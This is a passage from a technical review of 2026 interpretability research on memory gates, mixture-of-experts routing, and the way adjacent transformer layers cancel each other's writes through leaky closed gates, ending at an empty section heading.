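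A milder intervention is more informative. When Chen and colleagues stored DeepSeek's rows at about one bit per number, so that each row kept roughly the right direction but lost detail, the PopQA score fell by 3.9 points. The loss was 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 for the most popular. The TriviaQA score hardly changed. Each row both helps to set the gate and supplies the value that passes through it, so they also tested these roles separately. Using the coarse rows only for the gate did not lower the score, while using them only for the value lowered it by 4.0 points. In one case, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers* with the detailed rows but named Ellen Gilchrist with the coarse ones.

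If Engram contributed only a generic route through the network, losing detail in the rows should not affect obscure facts more than others. So the rows in DeepSeek's model probably carry specific content. But the pattern could also arise because the model knows obscure facts less firmly, so any disturbance might cause a wrong answer. Qwen's results also fit the pattern less neatly, with the largest loss in the second-least popular quarter.

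These models differ from Lin's in how gate values relate to frequency. In DeepSeek's model, gate values were lower for frequent phrases in all 18 combinations of layer, phrase length and type of text that Chen and colleagues measured, with rank correlations from −0.63 to −0.02. They averaged the four branches, so the result can't be due to selecting a favourable gate. They point out that the opposite tendency in Lin's small model was shrinking as training went on. If early training fixed the gate's behaviour, as Lin suggests, DeepSeek's much larger model should have kept that tendency.

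The finding agrees only partly with the original heatmaps. Names consist of rare phrases, and in the question about *The Pianoplayers* the gate was lowest at "The" (0.035) and highest in the title (0.20 to 0.26). But the original heatmaps also showed open gates at common expressions such as "By the way", while Chen and colleagues report low gate values for common phrases. Individual expressions can depart from the average, and the two papers studied different models. Even the highest gate value in the question is below 0.5, the value for an unrelated key, so "open" here only means more open than elsewhere.

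At DeepSeek's first memory layer, the strength of the gate is largely fixed for each phrase, regardless of context. On ordinary English text, the identity of the memory row explained 92% of the variation in gate strength among rows that came up at least five times. At the later layer the figure was 67%, and context made a large difference. For example, the gate for the "a good" row was about seven times higher in "key to a good holiday" than in "there is a good and clear reason".

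Chen and colleagues also found that each row affects DeepSeek's gate almost entirely through one or two combinations of its 256 entries, because the weights that produce the key use little else. This explains why coarse rows set the gate so accurately. It also means that the gate is unlikely to detect that a row belongs to the wrong novel, as long as the row looks like one for a rare name. Qwen's gate uses many more combinations, about 50 out of 160.

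The gate was nevertheless a good guide to which lookups mattered. Chen and colleagues gave some lookups more detail than others and compared ways of choosing them, keeping the amount of data read constant. In one setting, the PopQA score was 51.4% when they chose by the current gate, 50.2% by the row's average gate, 49.8% at random, and 49.5% by frequency. The gate multiplies any error in the value, which explains part of this result. The current gate's advantage over the average gate suggests that its variation with context is useful too, although the average-gate method was at a disadvantage because rare rows appeared too seldom for a reliable average.

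The substitution test from the video study would be more informative than any of these results. A researcher could ask the model who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, hold the gates at their original values, and replace the title's rows with those for another novel's title, or with an average over many titles. If the average restored the right answer after zeroing had removed it, the memory would be giving generic support, as in the scene predictor. If only the correct rows restored it, and the other novel's rows shifted the answer towards that novel's author, the model would be using the content it retrieved.

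## Whether expert routers sort tokens by subject

Engram's gate scales a single memory. The router in a mixture-of-experts model has a wider choice, because it selects among many experts, which replace the usual MLP in a layer. For each token, the router computes

g = P h

Here h is the token's hidden state, its vector as it enters the layer. P is a table of learned weights with one row per expert, and g contains one score per expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, multiplies each expert's output by a weight based on that expert's score, and adds the results. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses 4 for each token. The research model OLMoE-1B-7B has 64 and uses 8.

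### The case for subject specialists

A natural interpretation of expert routing is that each expert specialises in a subject, such as law or computer code, and the router sends each token to the expert in its subject. Developers of several open models, including OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, have reported that texts from different fields use noticeably different sets of experts. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) lists more recent evidence. One group removed half of a model's experts, and the model kept most of its ability to write code. Another found experts that respond mainly to particular languages, and a third switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off by disabling a small set of experts. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain" experts from "driver" experts, which it associates with a strong causal effect on predictions, and tests the effect of raising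 and lowering their routing weights.

In 2024, the developers of Mixtral, an earlier model, reported no obvious link between topic and choice of expert, and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts probably began training as copies of one existing network.

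### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues start from the router's formula. For two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂, the difference in scores is P h₁ − P h₂ = P(h₁ − h₂). If ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can lengthen a vector, then

‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

For example, if ‖P‖ is 2 and the hidden states are 0.1 apart, the two lists of scores can be at most 0.2 apart. Wang and colleagues tighten this bound by treating separately the directions in which hidden states vary most. With Π as the operation that keeps only those directions, and I − Π the operation that keeps the rest, the bound becomes

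‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ × ‖Π(h₁ − h₂)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h₁ − h₂)‖

The last term is small when the main directions contain nearly all the variation. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it was negligible with 1,200 directions, although the actual score differences were far below both bounds.

This argument is compatible with subject specialists. If a model gives legal texts similar hidden states, a linear router will tend to send them to similar experts. The argument shows that any sorting by subject must already be present in the hidden states, so the fact that an expert receives more tokens from one subject is no evidence that the router itself learned to recognise subjects.

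To test the bound, Wang and colleagues took 16 web texts and compared every pair of tokens in the middle layer of five models. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores in all five. Tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores and sometimes did not, so a plot of the pairs forms a triangle. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for similar expert usage, but the pairs with different hidden states and similar scores contradict the claim that they are necessary.

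"Sufficient" needs a qualification too, because the router keeps only the top-scoring experts, and a small change in score can change which ones it keeps. If a router keeps four experts, and the fourth and fifth highest scores are 1.31 and 1.30, a change of 0.02 can replace one expert with another. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 most important of the hidden states' 2,048 directions, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

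They also compared whole texts, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Texts with more similar hidden states used more similar experts, and a web text and a mathematical text were usually less alike than two texts from the same collection. Different fields do use different experts, as the developers reported, because their hidden states differ.

Routing is harder to interpret within a single subject. Wang and colleagues took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition math problems, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model. This shows that an author's way of writing can affect routing as much as the particular problem does. It doesn't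 test sorting by subject, since every text was mathematical.

In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, two texts on very different subjects, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, used nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. Their routing diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers were already preparing the answer, which always begins the same way in this model. The similarity weakened when they removed the standard formatting around the prompt. A study that records routing only while a model reads prompts could therefore miss differences that appear when the model writes.

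### What load balancing removes

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. To prevent this, developers often add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use. Wang and colleagues show that this penalty affects which information the router can use.

Each hidden state h is the sum of μ, which all tokens share, and ξ, which varies between tokens. The scores are therefore Pμ + Pξ. In an invented example with four experts, Pμ is 0.4 for the first and 0 for the others. This adds 0.4 to the first expert's score for every token, so its average share after a softmax is about 33%, compared with 22% for each of the others.

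For E experts and small scores z, a softmax is approximately 1/E + (z − z̄)/E, where z̄ is the average score. Averaged over all tokens, the ξ parts cancel, and the penalty (the squared distance from equal shares) is approximately

‖Pμ − average of Pμ‖² / E²

The shared component affects routing least when Pμ is the same for every expert. If it adds 0.1 to every score, for example, the ranking doesn't change and the router picks the same experts.

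The part that tokens share, μ, depends on which tokens the penalty averages over. In a batch of only legal text, "legal" is part of μ, and the penalty pushes the router to ignore it. In a batch of mixed texts, "legal" is part of ξ, and the router can still use it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could explain an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches use the same experts for every topic. Lasy and colleagues make a similar argument for why one expert might handle unrelated subjects, but note that OLMoE was trained on batches of four million tokens, which should contain many subjects.

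Some evidence suggests that real routers suppress shared directions. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, and the router gives less weight to the shared direction. Trinity-Mini, trained without this loss, shows no such suppression. However, it was also trained with a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser. Its hidden states also do not become more alike with depth, so there was less to suppress.

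### Counting the subjects in one expert

Lasy and colleagues ask whether a single subject describes everything that makes the router choose an expert. Their first hypothesis, domain specialisation, is that an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery. Their second, which they call superposed specialisation, is that it handles a mix of unrelated topics. They expect the second, for the same reason that superposition would let unrelated meanings share a neuron.

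To find the topics, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. These features often correspond to something a person can name. The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. The features predicted routing much better than the token alone did, so the router responds to more than the token's identity. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, they reached an F1 score of 0.73 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.30 for a prediction based on which experts each token usually gets.

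For each expert, Lasy and colleagues estimated how much each feature helped lift the expert's score above the selection threshold. They favoured features that helped mainly when the router chose the expert, and assigned each feature to at most one expert. They then took the top 20 features per expert, had a language model describe each one, turned the descriptions into vectors, and grouped nearby vectors using k-means clustering. The best number of clusters, by a statistical criterion, was about 50.

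An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. If each expert had one coherent domain, Lasy and colleagues argue, the number would be 1. If the features were scattered at random over 50 equal clusters, the expected number would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The observed values lie about a third of the way from 16.6 down to 1, which is a noticeable degree of coherence, though the paper describes them as slightly below random.

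Neither end of this scale is quite right. A medical expert whose features fell into separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and surgery would have a count of 3, although it fits the paper's definition of a domain specialist. With 50 clusters, a broad subject could easily cover several. At the other end, clusters of text are rarely equal in size. If ten of the 50 contained 80% of the features (again an invented figure), random assignment would give about 11.9 clusters per expert, close to what Lasy and colleagues found. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give a baseline with the right cluster sizes. Until someone does this, the counts show only that experts are not narrow, not how coherent they are.

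The written descriptions are more direct evidence that a single expert can respond to unrelated subjects. One expert responds to preprocessor directives in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices, and another responds to medical conditions and electronic components. No reasonable choice of clusters would put either pair under one subject.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, a large collection of texts that includes scientific papers, legal documents and program code. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus, so a value of 1 means no preference. If each subject had its own few experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high. In an early, a middle and a late layer, most values were close to 1, although some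 experts had strong preferences for sources such as GitHub or ArXiv. But a source only roughly matches a subject, since a general web collection contains law, medicine and cookery together.

### Changing an expert and watching the output

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) provide the best experimental case that individual experts have meaningful roles. They labeled experts and then intervened on them to see whether the model's output changed as the labels predicted.

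Each of their experts is equivalent to a single neuron. It reads one direction of the hidden state, applies a nonlinear function, and writes along one direction. To label an expert, they looked up which words its output direction makes more likely. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another in an earlier layer promotes the names of European capitals. The router maps each hidden state to a 64-dimensional vector and selects the experts whose own vectors point in the most similar directions.

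The same token can take different routes in different contexts. Ternovtsii and Bilak report that 86% of the experts differed for "bank" between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model picks four experts at a time, so the two contexts shared one of the seven distinct experts involved. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' observation that "apple" uses similar experts in everyday text and in code in the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, but increasingly different ones in later layers. The "bank" result doesn't establish that meaning is responsible, because the surrounding words also differed. Comparing two sentences about financial banks would show how much routing varies when the meaning stays the same.

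Words like "the" and "were" are both grammatical and very common, so a router that separates them from nouns might be responding to either property. To control more carefully for frequency, Ternovtsii and Bilak examined common content words such as "time" and "city", and matched 15 pairs of grammatical and content words by frequency. Grammatical class explained the separation better than frequency did in all eight layers.

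In the steering experiment, moving a token's routing point towards the expert for time words raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. The probability rose in 98% of the prompts, including those about recipes and chemical formulas. For places, the median increase was 56%. Legal words rose by 19% and scientific words by 18%. Moving the routing point also changes which neighbouring experts the router selects, so steering tests a region of the routing space rather than one expert.

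Suppressing an expert has a more specific effect. Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7% on relevant prompts, and blocking one place expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. Blocking a random expert changed nothing, but this control is weak. Each layer uses only 12 of its 1,024 experts for a token, so a random expert is almost never in use and blocking it would rarely have an effect. A better comparison would block another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives like "Moreover" also had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute this to the router rarely selecting those experts on the test prompts.

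Ternovtsii and Bilak also replaced the output direction of the place expert. The probability of place words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and did not change on others. Together with the suppression results, this is good evidence that at least some labels describe what an expert does to the output. But the labels mostly name types of word, such as times, places and numbers, rather than fields of knowledge. An expert that reads and writes along one direction can also have more than one meaning. Ternovtsii and Bilak call their experts monosemantic (having one meaning) "by construction", but their inspection found that about 15% were clear specialists and 65% had several meanings to a moderate degree.

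### Why expert size matters

| | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B | Ternovtsii and Bilak's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 20 billion | about 7 billion | 76–84 million |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Share of experts used | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| Size of one expert | many neurons | many neurons | one neuron |

An expert with many neurons can contain one neuron for place names and another for chemical suffixes, so a full-sized expert may not have a clear label even if a one-neuron expert does. The type of router seems less important. Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered a version of their model that used an ordinary linear router, and the probability of place words rose by as much as 293%. They do not claim that their results apply to larger experts or models.

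In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that full-sized experts in OLMoE and two other models perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than specializing in subjects or simply detecting tokens. One OLMoE expert comes close to a subject specialist, since it works mostly on legal and patent documents and promotes words such as "patents" and "inventor".

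Herbst and colleagues got their labels from a language model that saw the 20 texts in which an expert's output was largest. Another language model then used each label to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated others, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to OLMoE with a stricter test, the average F1 was 0.31, against 0.60 for labels built from features. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of positive examples. Herbst and colleagues used ten positives and ten negatives, so a scorer that always answers "active" would get 0.67, but it would get only 0.26 with the 15 positives and 85 negatives that Lasy and colleagues used. The positives also differ, because Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from an expert's strongest activations, the same selection that made the BERT neuron's themes look convincing.

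Herbst and colleagues also wrote new sentences from the labels for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the labelled expert should activate at the last "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the labelled expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, it went unselected 80% of the time. But OLMoE selects only 8 of 64 experts, so an average expert goes unselected for 87.5% of tokens, and almost any selected expert will rank among the top eight contributors. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence still shows that the labels predict routing. However, they calculated each expert's contribution without removing or changing any expert, so this isn't a causal test.

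Their statistical argument for narrow tasks has its own flaw. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert's output differed from the average for its layer. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups, which they interpret as specialisation in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging groups can never increase this kind of measure, so finer groups tend to give higher values whatever the experts do. Their random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect of group size.

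### A preference for a subject and a full description

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization by subject in the neurons inside the experts. They studied six models, including OLMoE but not gpt-oss-20b, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They measured a neuron's importance for a subject by the size of its output, including the router's weight for its expert, combined over all tokens. They then selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different subjects shared 15 to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%.

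Many of these differences could come from vocabulary, since code and Chinese contain distinctive tokens. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on tokens that occur in every subject, and most of the difference remained. Format also mattered, since multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

The neurons for a subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. In OLMoE, about 17% of experts had significantly more than their share of the neurons that were important only for a given subject. The router sent these experts 13.5 percentage points more of that subject's traffic than of other subjects' traffic. Across the six models, the difference ranged from 3.65 to 26.01 points. Part of the link between neurons and routing is built into the measure, because an expert that receives more mathematical tokens accumulates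 more importance for mathematics. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tokens each expert received, the median correlations fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38 but stayed positive in every model.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about the word "specialisation". Suppose a router chooses an expert for 60% of legal tokens and 10% of all others, and legal text is 2% of the corpus. The router is six times as likely to choose this expert for a legal token as for any other, and removing the expert might well damage the model's legal writing. Yet only about 11% of the tokens it processes are legal, so it looks like a legal expert to someone who starts from legal text but not to someone who examines all its tokens. Wang and colleagues explain where such a routing preference comes from, Zhou and colleagues measure it, and Lasy and colleagues show that it doesn't describe the whole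 expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak address a different question, showing that some very small experts have predictable effects on the output.

The papers leave open how strong subject preferences are in a given model. Routing may be nearly flat in gpt-oss-20b but show a 26-point difference in Qwen3-30B-A3B because their developers trained them differently, or merely because one was tested on mixed sources and the other on hand-picked subjects. Running both models on the same texts would decide between these explanations. For OLMoE's legal expert, the most useful texts would be patents and ordinary news that both contain words such as "claim" and "application". If the router chose the expert equally often in both, its choice would depend on the words and not the subject.

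## Whether a layer rejects what the previous layer proposed

An MLP has one gate for each neuron, so these gates far outnumber routers, and most are closed at any given token. Researchers rarely interpret them individually, but they matter when interpreting whole layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's work, contrary to the common view that later layers build on what earlier ones added to the residual stream. The paper suggested that one layer proposes features and the next rejects the wrong ones. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) confirmed the cancellation but traced it mainly to closed gates that still let a little signal through.

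### Layers that write against each other

A layer's write is the vector it adds to a token's residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues measured the cosine between the writes of every pair of layers, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If layers only add new content or reinforce old content, the cosines should be zero or positive. Over about 100,000 tokens, the writes of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), and some pairs reached −0.4. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. For layers further apart, the average cosine was not negative.

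A cosine of −0.2 means that only 4% of the squared length of the next layer's write lies along the previous layer's write, but a cosine of that size is still far too large to be chance. Llama 3.1 8B uses vectors with 4,096 entries, and the cosine between two random vectors of that size typically differs from zero by about 0.016 (1/√4096). Real writes vary less than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared each layer's write at one token with the next layer's write at a different token. These cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The opposition therefore appears only when both writes belong to the same token, so it can't be explained by the two layers simply writing in fixed, opposite directions.

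The pattern was absent in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training, had appeared by 21%, and then strengthened. Within each layer, most of the opposition comes from the MLP.

### Why it looked like selective rejection

The opposition could still come from a confound, such as the kind of token. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's write in steps from zero to double its size and measured the next layer's response. The opposition grew almost in proportion to the write. When they removed the write, the next layer's output often pointed slightly along the write's original direction instead of against it. The next layer therefore responds to the write itself.

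They then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole write or only parts of it. For small changes in its input, a layer behaves approximately like a table of multipliers called its Jacobian. They made this table symmetric, which let them split the space into perpendicular directions, each with a number called its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer writes one unit against every unit of that direction in its input, removing it completely. An eigenvalue of +0.5 means the layer adds another half unit for every unit in its input.

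Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases in which adjacent layers opposed each other and plotted the eigenvalues of the 50 directions that made up most of the previous layer's write. The values clustered near −1 and near +0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, they clustered near 0. A layer that shrank everything equally would show a single cluster, so the researchers concluded that the correction is selective.

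Patrawala and colleagues present their propose-and-reject hypothesis as a framework that fits their results, but say that they "do not explicitly test" it. Suppose the model is processing the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". The next layer can use attention to read the earlier digits and remove the two features that do not fit.

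Differences between tokens seemed to support the idea that a layer rejects what the previous layer proposed. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many adjacent pairs of layers had a cosine below −0.1 at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 12.4 for a line break and 7.6 for "sustainability", and numbers, dates and punctuation generally had high counts. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that such tokens depend more on their context, so there is more to correct. But token class is an alternative explanation, as it was for the router plots.

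Some of the highest counts also rest on less data than they seem. "Jul" occurs exactly 100 times in 100 generated texts, with a count of 14 every time. It almost certainly comes from a date in the fixed header before every request, so the 100 occurrences amount to one measurement. The header is also near the start of the text, where a token has little earlier context to depend on.

### Splitting the cancellation into three parts

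The scaling experiment showed that the next layer writes against the previous layer's write, but it didn't test whether the next layer would write against any other vector of the same size. Dam and Gopalakrishnan split the effect into parts and then tested this.

Let v be the previous layer's write. They measure how far each part of the next layer's output points along v, and divide by the length of v. They then run the next layer's MLP again with v subtracted from its input and everything else unchanged. This gives three quantities:

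- A is what the next layer's attention writes along v.
- C, which they call co-writing, is what the MLP writes along v when v is missing from its input.
- D, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along v when v is present.

With v present, the MLP writes C − D, so for the whole layer

projection on v = A + C − D

This equation holds by definition, and the layers cancel whenever D is larger than A + C. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, A is −0.007, C is 0.148 and D is 0.276. For every 100 units that the previous layer writes, the next layer's attention removes 0.7. Its MLP would add 14.8 units without that write, but the write lowers the MLP's contribution by 27.6. Together, the attention and MLP remove 13.5 units.

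Dam and Gopalakrishnan averaged these quantities over the layers where the earlier paper reported the effect. They also corrected the cosine for a few unusually large entries and for the part of each layer's write that all tokens share.

| Model | A | C | D | A + C − D | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 | −0.127 |
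| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.148 | −0.048 | −0.052 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| Pythia-160m (no gates) | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 (no gates) | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.148 |

The table changes the interpretation of both exceptions, GPT-2 and Phi-3-mini. GPT-2 damps the previous write, but its attention and co-writing add more than the damping removes. Phi-3-mini slightly cancels the previous write once the component shared by all tokens is removed. It had looked like an exception because its cosine without that correction is +0.083.

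The same split explains what happened when Patrawala and colleagues removed the previous write. Without v there is nothing to damp, so only A and C remain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they add up to about 0.14, whether v is missing from the MLP's input alone or from the whole layer's input. The positive cosine that Patrawala and colleagues observed may be what the next layer writes anyway, rather than the compensation for the loss that it had seemed to be.

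The concentration in adjacent layers also doesn't require a mechanism aimed at the previous layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed each write one layer further and found that the MLP there still damped it at 90 to 95% of the earlier rate. But the layer in between had usually removed part of the write, and attention wrote more in its direction. The two effects roughly balanced, so the cosine two layers apart was between −0.062 and +0.063 in the ten gated models.

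### The finding replicated

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also ran the code that Patrawala and colleagues had released. Adjacent layers cancelled again, though less strongly on average than the reported −0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean cosine over the relevant layers was −0.123, and the strongest pair reached −0.212. The reported −0.2 may be closer to the most common value than to the mean, because Patrawala and colleagues describe a distribution with its main peak near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, which would pull the mean towards zero.

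The effect also varies a good deal between families. Mistral-7B averages only −0.035 over these layers, even though Mistral is one of the original five. With that qualification, the cancellation is real, and only its cause is disputed.

The main measurements used sixteen educational web pages, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated them on sixteen Wikipedia articles. The damping changed by at most 0.013 in any model, and A + C by at most 0.032. Each of the sixteen models had the same sign of A + C − D on both datasets (negative in ten models and positive in six). The models also kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Both datasets consist mostly of careful explanatory prose, so conversation or program code would be a harder test.

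### How a closed gate leaks

Damping could still be a form of rejection, and the next step was to find the neurons responsible. In a gated MLP, one neuron computes

output = φ(t) × (u · z) × d

Here z is the token's vector after normalisation, and u · z measures how much of the direction u it contains. The neuron writes along its output direction d. The gate value is φ(t), where t is another number computed from z. Most of the gated models in the study use SiLU for φ, which is t multiplied by the sigmoid of t. Gemma uses a similar function, GELU. For a large positive t, both are close to t. For a negative t, both are slightly negative, with minimums of −0.278 for SiLU and −0.170 for GELU.

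Suppose a neuron reads one direction and writes along the same direction at half strength, and the token's vector contains 0.4 of that direction. This example ignores normalisation.

If t is 2, the gate is open and SiLU gives 1.762. The neuron writes 1.762 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.352, and the amount in the residual stream rises from 0.4 to 0.752.

If t is −1, the gate is closed and SiLU gives −0.269. The neuron writes −0.269 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.054, so the amount along the direction falls from 0.4 to 0.346. If the vector had contained −0.4, the neuron would have written +0.054 and the result would have been −0.346. The amount shrinks by 13.4% in both cases. A ReLU gate, which is exactly zero for any negative t, would leave both amounts unchanged.

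Now suppose that 0.3 of the original 0.4 came from the previous layer. Without it, the neuron would have read 0.1 and written −0.013 instead of −0.054. The 0.3 therefore lowered the neuron's output by 0.040, and the damping is that drop as a percentage of 0.3, or 13.4%. It would be the same if the 0.3 had come from a much earlier layer, since the neuron reads only the total.

A single neuron shrinks a vector along only one direction. If a second closed neuron does the same along a perpendicular direction, any vector in the plane of those two directions shrinks by 13.4%, whatever it represents. A real layer has thousands of neurons that read overlapping directions with different strengths, so the shrinkage is uneven, but on average it affects everything the layer reads.

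Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, had already described the reversal in single neurons. They examined twelve models and found that many neurons in the early and middle layers write along the direction they read, which they call enrichment. In one of their examples, a neuron strengthens the prediction "review" when the model predicts a verb. If the model weakly predicts something other than a verb, the gate value turns slightly negative and the neuron weakens "review", so the reversal in that one neuron looks like a small, sensible correction.

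The effect is much less specific when added up over a layer. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a typical token. In the layers they studied, 53% to 91% of neurons were strengthening neurons, meaning that their output direction points at least partly along the direction they read. On average, a gated MLP wrote against a random direction by 15% to 46% of its size.

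They also split the damping of the previous write among four groups of neurons, according to whether a neuron's gate was open or closed and whether its weights strengthen or weaken what it reads. In Llama-3.2-1B, the total damping was 0.497. Closed strengthening neurons contributed 0.531, open strengthening neurons took away 0.045 because an open gate amplifies, and the other two groups contributed little. Across the ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons accounted for between 71% and 140% of the damping. The share exceeds 100% when the other neurons together reduce the damping.

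The leak also helps predict which tokens show more cancellation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan used partial correlations to control for position, frequency and whether a token was a number or punctuation. In every gated model, the next layer wrote more strongly against the previous write at tokens where the closed gates leaked more. The partial correlations ranged from −0.49 to −0.07, so the leak leaves much of the variation between tokens unexplained.

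Cancellation can also occur without leaking gates. Pythia-160m has no gates and still cancels, because its active neurons tend to write against the directions they read. OLMo-1B, a gated model, began to cancel in the same way. When its cosine first turned negative, after between 33 and 64 billion tokens of training, closed gates contributed almost nothing. By three trillion tokens, they supplied 71% of the damping of the previous write. During that run, the damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304, while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175.

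### Writes from other tokens and random directions

If the next layer rejects particular proposals, it should treat the write it has just received differently from other vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by adding small amounts of different vectors to the same MLP inputs and measuring the damping of each. The vectors included one from the same layer at another token, one from the same layer in another document, a random vector, and the token's own previous write with its entries shuffled, which keeps its length but changes its direction.

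| Direction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own previous write | 0.263 | 0.181 | 0.178 |
| Same layer, another token | 0.289 | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| Same layer, another document | 0.296 | 0.218 | 0.185 |
| Own previous write, shuffled | 0.255 | 0.184 | 0.148 |
| Random direction | 0.255 | 0.184 | 0.148 |

Dam and Gopalakrishnan put another token's write through the next layer's MLP. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the token's own previous write slightly less than the other token's write, with a ratio between 0.88 and 0.99. Patrawala and colleagues instead compared the two layers' outputs at different tokens. They couldn't detect general shrinkage this way because the next layer never received the other token's write.

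The result for other tokens is compatible with propose-and-reject. Another token's write contains features chosen for a different context, so a layer that removes unsuitable features might well remove more of it. The random direction is much harder to explain this way, because it contains no proposal to reject, yet Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still damps it by 0.255, compared with 0.263 for the real write. Rejection of unsuitable content could explain the small differences between the rows, but not the damping of about 0.25 that they all share.

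Dam and Gopalakrishnan then repeated the eigenvalue analysis on the same model and text, and found the same two clusters. Of the 50 directions that made up most of the previous write, 37% had eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29% had eigenvalues above +0.25. For a write from another token, the figures were 41% and 16%, and for a random direction they were 18% and 8%. So the pattern that had suggested selective correction also appears for a write that the layer would never receive.

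They also point out that the original comparison between cases with and without opposition was circular. Patrawala and colleagues sorted the cases by the cosine between the two writes, which is negative mainly when the layer shrinks its input. In the cases with a cosine near zero, the layer shrank everything less, including random directions. The two sets of cases therefore differed in how much the layer shrinks its input in general, not specifically in how it treats the previous write.

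### Removing the leak

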